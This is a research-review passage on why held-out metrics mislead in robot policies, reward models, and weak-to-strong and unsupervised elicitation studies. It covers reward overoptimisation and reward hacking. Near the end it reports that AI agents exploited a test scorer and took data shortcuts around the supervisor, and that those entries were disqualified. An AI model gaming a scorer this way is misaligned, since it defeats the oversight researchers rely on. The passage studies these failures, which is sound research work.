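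Recent work on robots has concentrated on action error, because measuring state distance requires running every candidate. Cowling compared the ordinary action error of 82 checkpoints with their success in 930 attempts on a real arm. Within each type of policy, those with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations alone could account for this. Among policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, the error didn't predict which would do better.

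Cowling also shows why held-out demonstrations don't detect the most common failure, in which the arm never starts to move. The demonstrator always moved the arm, so the recordings contain no examples of this failure, and a policy scores well on their idle opening seconds by staying still. Removing those seconds from the training data for one type of policy raised its success rate from 5% to 49%, although its validation scores got slightly worse.

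The training loss can be even more misleading than action error. Many robot policies generate actions by removing noise from a random starting point, and their loss measures how well they remove noise at every stage, not how good the final action is. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess-playing robot policy trained on 100 demonstrations had its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, when its success rate was 0%. With further training, the loss more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%.

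*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures action error only where precision matters, such as during a grasp. An AI model marks these moments in each demonstration. Across 27 simulated policies, this error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary action error (−1 would be perfect). The policy with the lowest error on the new measure was also the most successful, while the policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower.

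The evidence from real robots is thinner. Each comparison had only four policies, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. The score was also less consistent on two tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. Huang and colleagues warn that it can misjudge a policy that solves the task in a valid way not shown in the demonstrations.

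Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, allow for harmless variation. They look at how much the demonstrator's actions differ in similar states and set a tolerance $\eta$ from that. With a single group of actions, a deviation $\delta$ gives a step the score

$$p_t = \exp\big(-\max(\delta_t/\eta_t - 1,\;0)\big)$$

Any deviation within the tolerance scores 1. For each step, the method multiplies all the scores up to and including that step, then averages these products. An early mistake therefore lowers the average more than a late one, which reflects that the policy would probably never reach the later recorded states. In a ten-step task, a single deviation of twice the tolerance gives an average of 0.49 at step three and 0.87 at step nine. Average action error would be the same in both cases.

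On eight simulated two-handed tasks, the average rank correlation with success was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for action error. Validation loss had correlations of at least 0.77 on six of the tasks but ranked checkpoints largely backwards on the other two, and a user wouldn't know which kind of task they had. In 1,800 trials on a real arm, RACE also ranked checkpoints better than the older scores.

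RACE has its own settings, such as how many similar states to compare. Kim and colleagues tuned them for each task, and using one set for all tasks lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. A user without success rates to tune against should probably expect a correlation closer to 0.69. Kim and colleagues also caution that RACE can't show whether a policy would recover from an error, and that its scores rank policies without estimating how often they succeed.

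## What does a reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences show?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons held out of training in which it gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. This is the field's default check. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), it is popular mainly because it needs preference labels but no true reward. Accuracy measures agreement with the raters on the kind of responses they were shown, but a policy trained on the reward may produce very different ones.

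### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Reward models for language models use the same formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to video clips, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, training minimises the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

over the recorded comparisons. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the two are level it is 0.69, and if the chosen response trails by 2 it is 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong.

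Accuracy ignores how much higher the reward model scores the preferred response, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 2. Its maximum is also below 100%, because raters are inconsistent. If they pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 75% of their choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. The best reward model agreed with 67% of the votes. We can't tell from this figure alone how many of the other 33% were the model's mistakes rather than the voters'.

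Raters can also be consistently wrong. If they prefer confident answers to correct ones, the held-out comparisons contain the same bias as the training data, and a reward model that learns the bias is more accurate on them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar problem with judging the finished policy by human approval. Since approval was also the training signal, failures in training and in evaluation tend to occur together.

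### One response in a thousand

Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly, except that it scores answers with an invented citation above everything else when they are actually the worst. If these answers make up 1 in 1,000 of the policy's responses, a random pair of responses includes at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.999^2$, or about 0.2%, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. A held-out set of 1,000 random pairs would contain about two such pairs on average, and 14% of the time it would contain none.

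The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If any of the $n$ has an invented citation, the reward model picks it. The chance of this is $1 - 0.999^n$:

| Responses sampled | Chance of choosing an invented citation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

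Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. It usually includes a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the initial policy. Under the policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty, each response's probability is its initial probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose answers with invented citations score 1 point higher than the rest, which all score about the same. Their share of responses would rise from 0.1% to 13% if $\lambda$ is 0.2, and to 96% if $\lambda$ is 0.1. Training may stop before their share gets that high, but more training raises it.

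In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies learned to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, using a separate reward model for each. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, while another reward model not used in training gave them low ones. Rescoring a policy's responses with a second reward model is an easy way to find such errors, although it can't reveal mistakes that both models share.

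Errors do much less damage when they are spread evenly over all responses. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If $d$ is the true reward's share of the total variance, the accuracy works out to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

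An accuracy of 75% means that $d$ is one half, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has a true reward 2.3 standard deviations above average. This reward model is wrong on 25% of pairs and still picks excellent responses, while the one that gives high scores to invented citations is wrong on 0.2% and picks the worst type of response most of the time. The effect of optimising against a reward model depends on which responses it misjudges, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

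### What a guarantee would need

The example works for any reward function and any sufficiently rare response. Suppose a terrible response makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test data, and a learned reward matches the true reward except that it gives that response the top score. The learned reward misranks at most about $2\varepsilon$ of random pairs, but a policy that fully optimises it gives the terrible response every time. High accuracy therefore can't rule out the worst result unless the test data contain enough of every bad response to reveal an error about it. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this problem by Fluri and colleagues, subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret".

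In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues prove a guarantee with a condition of this kind. It uses a distance between reward functions called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which ignores differences that can't change which policy is best, such as scale and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount. For example, a robot might earn points for approaching a bin and lose them for backing away. Over a whole run, these extra points depend only on where the robot started, so they don't favour any policy.

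To remove shaping, EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

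which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Let $R$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, with optimal policies $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, and let $G_R$ be the total true reward that a policy collects. The theorem states that

$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

The left side is the regret, the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. On the right, $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ describes coverage and must be large enough that neither optimal policy ever makes a transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs under the coverage distribution.

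Suppose the task is a single decision, so $\gamma$ is 0, and the true reward has a typical size of 1. If the correlation is 0.98, the distance is 0.1. With perfect coverage, $K$ is 1 and the regret is at most 1.6. But if the optimised policy always gives a response that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the coverage data, $K$ is at least 1,000 and the bound rises to at least 1,600. The true rewards of any two responses are likely to differ by far less than that, so the bound is too loose to be useful in this case.

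*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that with a very broad coverage distribution, EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. STARC (standardised reward comparison) also puts both rewards into a standard form, rescales them to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Its standard form accounts for how the environment responds to actions. For example, if an action leads to one of two states by chance, only the average reward matters, so moving reward between the outcomes without changing the average makes no difference. Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

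A small STARC distance limits the worst-case regret, and a large one means that some optimisation would lead to high regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC provides neither bound for their definition of regret, which covers every pair of policies instead of only the optimal ones. Unlike EPIC, however, STARC requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

Both distances compare a learned reward with the true one, so they can't validate a learned reward when the true one is hidden, but they are useful for testing validators on benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues also suggest computing distances between learned rewards and looking for clusters, because a reward that several methods arrive at is more likely to be correct. This assumes the methods don't share the same errors.

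### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how optimisation affects the true reward would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels, optimised policies against these smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

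The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. They call this overoptimisation. They measured how far a policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point, which for best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

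where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Best-of-n sampling then peaks at a gold score of 0.83 with about 43 samples, and with 1,000 samples the score is down to 0.66. A user without the gold score can't see the peak.

The fall in true reward requires errors that are more common or more serious among high-scoring responses. Evenly spread noise can't explain it, because in the model with independent normal noise, a higher-scoring response always has a higher expected true reward. More optimisation in that model helps less than it seems to, but it never hurts.

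The experiment also offered some support for held-out checks. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold scores after best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence, and all their reward models shared a design and a source of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance.

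*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It proposes a different, square-root-logarithmic curve, which fits well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Several groups have trained policies on many reward models to see whether the more accurate ones gave better results. They often measured accuracy on a public benchmark. An early benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), contains pairs in which one answer has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a factual error.

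Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same starting model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained one policy on the gold model and one on the other reward model, then computed the second policy's improvement as a share of the first's.

Frick and colleagues had nine popular reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the top-scoring responses, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models without knowing which was which.

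Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, in which the reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models by reinforcement learning with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard.

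| Study | Reward models | How they were used | Measure of true quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven skill tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-n | Gold model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Reinforcement learning | Gold model | 0.61 |
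| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Gold model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The first two studies report ordinary correlations and the others rank correlations, so small differences between rows mean little. But accuracy predicts the results of light optimisation better than those of reinforcement learning. The invented citations suggest that this is because a type of response that occurs once in 1,000 rarely turns up among 16 samples, so a reward model's errors on such responses hardly matter.

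Wen and colleagues probably got higher correlations than Shang and colleagues because of how the reward models within each study differed from one another. Wen and colleagues used random label flips, which add fairly uniform errors and are the easiest case for predicting policy performance from accuracy. Shang and colleagues' 13 reward models came from different developers and could differ in their biases as well as their overall quality. Even in the easier case, policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform very differently.

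The human votes are the most realistic evidence, but they cover only nine reward models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared 12 measures across 12 domains and identified the best predictor after seeing the votes, which is a form of oracle selection. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories raised the correlation to 0.80. They argue that this is because a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain, which makes sense but needs testing on new reward models.

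RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. All nine reward models already scored highly on the benchmark, so the remaining differences between them may have come from tuning to it. Despite these high scores, four of the nine trained policies got slightly lower ratings than the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error.

Reward models can also be much less accurate on the tasks that matter than on average. *Position* (2026) compared three robot reward models with human rankings of robot attempts. The models agreed less with the human rankings as the tasks became more subtle, and agreement fell to between 52% and 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In Wen and colleagues' language experiments, best-of-n results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding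 prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual people's preferences, reports that its scores are more closely linked to policy quality than those of other benchmarks.

With a fixed budget for held-out data, collecting more responses per prompt is generally better than adding prompts. Wen and colleagues found that increasing the responses per prompt from two to five raised the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.69 for most measures. The advantage shrank as the test set grew.

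### When the more accurate reward model is the worse teacher

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. The worst reward models on their benchmark produced poor policies, but those with scores from 50 to 68 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models produced much worse policies. These had been built from a different version of Llama than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. A user is therefore better off applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's base model than downloading the highest-scoring model.

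This experiment may hide overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues report the checkpoint from each reward model's runs that scored best on the final tests. If a policy improved and then collapsed, they would report its peak score.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason why accuracy is not enough. A reward model that scores gibberish 0 and fluent answers between 0.98 and 1, all in the right order, has perfect accuracy. But a policy that already writes fluently gets almost the same reward for every answer, so it has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the rewards over the policy's own responses. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

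They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on six reward models, including one they built to have perfect accuracy but low reward variance. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the initial policy's own responses and −0.51 when it was measured on responses from other models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the specially built model, so they show that accuracy can mislead, but not that it usually does.

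Accuracy matters more as training continues. Policies trained on some of the less accurate reward models improved faster at first than policies trained on the true reward, but they levelled off sooner, and their true reward could fall. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so reward variance doesn't matter and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

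Studies differ on whether accuracy should be measured on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. The results probably differ because Razin and colleagues deliberately varied how much of the reward models' training data came from the policy, which made the two accuracies diverge. Wen and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same pairs, apart from the flipped labels.

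Some reward errors can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with one excellent response worth 1, one mediocre response worth 0.8, and bad responses worth −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training on the true reward made the policy concentrate on it first, and progress stalled. When the mediocre response had a false reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the excellent one.

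They used this analysis to define an adjusted accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if the rejected responses all score below the policy's current average, because training won't make those responses more common. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than unadjusted accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4. Users can compute it without the true reward, because it requires only the preference labels and some samples from the policy.

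### Good policies from wrong rewards

Even a high true return doesn't always show that a method learned the reward. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) replaced every logged reward in common offline reinforcement learning benchmarks with zero or another constant. On many of the benchmarks, policies trained on the constant rewards did about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, report the same problem and conclude that these benchmarks are poorly suited to evaluating learned rewards.

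*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) showed that offline reinforcement learning can produce good and safe policies even when trained on the negative of the true reward. This happens because offline algorithms are pessimistic about anything the logged data doesn't cover, so the policy learns to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. If the data contains mostly competent behaviour, that alone can produce a competent policy. For example, if every recording in which a robot falls ends at the fall, the robot can stay within the data only by remaining upright.

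In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models with markedly different accuracy on held-out preferences led to similar policies on 12 tasks from D4RL, a widely used offline benchmark. The paper treats this as another case of the weak link between reward models and policies. But training on offline benchmarks can produce good policies even without reward information, so these tasks may have been unable to show a difference. In *ResponseRank* (2025), which used simulated locomotion and driving tasks, more accurate reward models generally did lead to better policies.

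Researchers can test whether a policy's score depends on the learned reward by training another policy with a constant reward. Suppose policies trained on the true reward, the learned reward and a reward of zero score 94, 92 and 90 respectively. The learned reward yields 98% of the true reward's score, but it closes only half of the four-point gap between zero reward and the true reward. If the policy trained on zero reward also scores 94, the benchmark can't distinguish a good learned reward from a useless one. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* found that the reward matters more when the logged data contains widely varying behaviour or comes from several tasks, because staying close to the data then doesn't determine which task to do.

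## Were weak-supervision results tuned on the answers they claim to do without?

Researchers study weak supervision on tasks with known answers, which they hide from the model during training. The researchers still have the answers, which can influence when they stop training, which settings they choose and which of several methods they feature in the paper. The main studies differ greatly in how much of this influence they allow.

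### How much of the gap a student closes

In weak-to-strong training, a small supervisor labels data for a larger student, and a copy of the student trained on true labels sets the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, which Burns and colleagues use to measure success, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor judges 62% of comparisons correctly, the ceiling is 72%, and the student ends training at 64%. The student has recovered 2 of the 10 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 20%. If an earlier checkpoint had reached 64.5%, reporting that one would raise the PGR to 25%. The narrower the gap, the more a small gain from selection raises the PGR.

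Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Those 2023 models are long out of date, but later studies still follow the protocol. With plain training on weak labels, the largest students often had a PGR above 50% on language tasks. Their PGR ranged from near zero to above 40% in chess, depending on the supervisor, and was usually about 10% in reward modelling.

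### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

With unlimited data, a student trained on weak labels should copy its supervisor exactly, which would give a PGR of zero. In practice, it can learn the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once.

Burns and colleagues measured how much a student would gain if training stopped when it scored highest on the true labels. In reward modelling, this raised PGR by about 5 points compared with training to the end. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Some of this gain is luck because, as they note, the best of many noisy measurements is slightly too high.

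Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training, because the student's agreement with them can keep rising while it learns the supervisor's mistakes. In an invented example, the supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the ceiling on the student's accuracy is 90%.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the supervisor is right | 95% | 98% |
| Right where the supervisor is wrong | 45% | 20% |
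| Agreement with weak labels | 83% | 93% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| PGR | 50% | 23% |

A user with only weak labels would keep the late checkpoint and lose more than half of the PGR.

Burns and colleagues wrote that using true labels to decide when to stop training "does not constitute a valid method", and presented it as a way to measure the problem. They got their highest reward-modelling results, a PGR of 30% to 40%, by combining it with extra training on the text of the responses. They said this combination illustrated what perfect stopping could achieve.

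### Choosing everything else

For their main results, Burns and colleagues did not use true labels to decide when to stop training. On language tasks, they trained for two passes through the data and used held-out weak labels to choose the stopping point. In chess and reward modelling, they trained for a fixed number of passes.

They did use true labels to choose other settings. According to their appendix, they tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets, leaving 14 untouched. In the main text, they say they held out about half of the language tasks. Either way, the results on the held-out tasks show what a user could get by tuning on tasks with known answers and reusing the settings.

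The researchers' most successful method on language tasks adds a confidence term to the training loss, which rewards the student for confident answers even when they differ from the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term treats the highest-scoring half of each batch as "yes" answers, which suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced the true answers beforehand. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels. They report that the balancing mattered in only a few settings.

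The choice of method is a more serious case of oracle selection. The headline comparison by Burns and colleagues shows the best method for each kind of task: the confidence term for a language task, extra training on the response text for reward modelling, and bootstrapping for chess. In bootstrapping, each model in a series of increasing size labels data for the next. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues also tried about ten other techniques, most of which helped little or not at all. They acknowledge that no method worked everywhere, so someone with a new task and no true labels wouldn't know which to use.

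### A replication that stopped on weak labels

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. It used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, and used true labels only on the test set. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. On the other 21, the student beat its supervisor.

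The basic effect therefore still appears when true labels aren't used to decide when to stop training, but the improvements to it were much less reliable. Training with the confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the term made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about 1.3% of the time. However, EleutherAI's tests, which also use the size of each difference, gave probabilities of 7.9% and 13.5%. This suggests that the term made results worse by relatively large amounts on some of the other five datasets.

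EleutherAI also tried retraining a new student on the first student's answers, dropping the examples whose labels looked most suspicious, and replacing the weak labels with a simpler classifier's predictions. None of these consistently helped. Burns and colleagues had reported large gains from the confidence term with much larger students but little effect at the sizes EleutherAI used, so the comparison doesn't refute those gains.

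### Labels that a model gives itself

Unsupervised elicitation dispenses with the supervisor as well. It tries to get a pretrained model to apply what it already knows, without any labels from outside. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$ that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score is

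$$U = \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

where $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I$, giving every example the same label could score well. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
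2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls over time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, which can also revise earlier labels.

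The table gives the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels and of models trained on outside labels. For Alpaca, which contains pairs of chatbot responses, each outside label is a single human judgement, and the test uses the majority of four human judgements.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
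| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | |

The last column shows results for an older unsupervised method, which trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to give opposite and confident answers to a statement and its negation. This training doesn't establish which of the two answers means "true", and the probe's accuracy depends on which layer of the network it reads. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported the best result over all layers and both ways of assigning "true", and picking that result requires true labels. This favours the older method, so ICM's real lead over it is probably larger.

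ICM's results were so close to those from training on true labels that its inventors thought them "too good to be true". To check for leaked labels, they repeated the experiment on different datasets and ran the search on a copy of the data with the labels deleted. One of the inventors also reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code. These checks make it unlikely that the labels entered the search by accident.

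Even if leaks are ruled out, the settings could have been chosen using true labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues set $\alpha$ without true labels or validation data, starting at 50 and lowering it to 20 or 30 if the search rejected too many labels. But they started with eight random labels because that often worked well in experiments, so a user would be relying on those experiments.

ICM can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on some other quality, such as rhyme, could be just as coherent, so the coherence score could be high even when the method had failed.

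The results were also more mixed on a larger task. Reward models trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons were more accurate on average with high-quality human labels than with ICM. When scored by another, stronger reward model, an assistant trained with the ICM reward model still matched one trained with human labels on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

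### Harder tests for unsupervised methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth tends to be the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested several ways of prompting and probing Llama models on them.

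| Difficulty | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A feature more prominent than truth | Choose the correct maths solution when a professor agrees with one at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| A feature more prominent than truth | Judge whether political statements are factually correct | Nearly all methods tracked political leaning more closely than correctness |
| Unbalanced data | Detect malicious computer commands after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | No method that used these data exceeded an AUC of 0.75 |
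| Unanswerable questions | Score maths solutions mixed with political value judgements | Every method was overconfident about the value judgements |

Less noticeable features did less harm. Changing a solution's punctuation moved most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense moved it by less than 2.

On malicious commands, a probe trained on very easy labelled statements about which number is larger did better than the unsupervised methods when it used the 70-billion-parameter model, reaching an AUC of 0.87. Its AUC was only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The unbalanced data didn't affect the probe because it never trained on them.

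To test how methods handle unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. A method that gave every value judgement the same neutral score could approach 100%, while one that scored value judgements and maths solutions alike would get 50%. Every method scored below 60%, although some had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths.

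This study also used true labels to set up its probes. The researchers chose the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on the original maths problems, and they scored each unsupervised probe in whichever direction gave the higher AUC. A probe with an AUC of 0.35 therefore counts as 0.65, and even random probes average above 0.5. A user without labels would probably see worse results, which strengthens the finding that these methods are unreliable.

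The probes used the layer that worked best on the unaltered maths problems, which may slightly exaggerate how much accuracy they lost when the problems were altered. This choice can't explain the whole loss, because prompting methods, which don't involve choosing a layer, also became less accurate.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes, or adding easy labelled examples to unsupervised training, would solve these problems. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They did not test weak-to-strong training or ICM with fine-tuning, but they did test a relative of ICM that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples and then receives those labelled examples in its next prompt.

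### Nine agents with access to a scorer

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training. The supervisor was again Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3 with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

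Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each had a different suggested starting direction, and they shared code and findings. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

The agents couldn't see the true labels directly, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that held the labels and returned the PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The figure of 0.97 therefore partly reflects luck and information that a user wouldn't have. The human baseline was also the best of several tuned methods, but the agents almost certainly had many more attempts.

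The agents also found ways to exploit the scorer and to bypass the supervisor through shortcuts in the data. The researchers had not predicted any of these, but *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that they detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions prevented the abuse only when the limits were very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

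Tests on new datasets provide better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to checking maths answers and computer code. According to Anthropic, the best one had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

The agents could not have achieved 0.94 on maths through lucky choices on the chat data alone, so something in the best method carries over. But the researchers could retune the method's settings, though not the method itself, for each new dataset. If they used true scores for the retuning, the transferred results still include some oracle selection. A user would also have to choose between the two methods, and on code the wrong choice would be worse than using neither. A stricter test would fix the method and its settings in advance, or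 fix a label-free rule for choosing them, and then run it once on new data.

A separate test set isn't enough if the agents can tune against it. The chat scorer included data from sources other than those of the training examples, and this data also counted towards the agents' PGR. On maths and code, some methods that relied on shortcuts also did well on the harder test questions, because the same shortcuts worked there. For this reason, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

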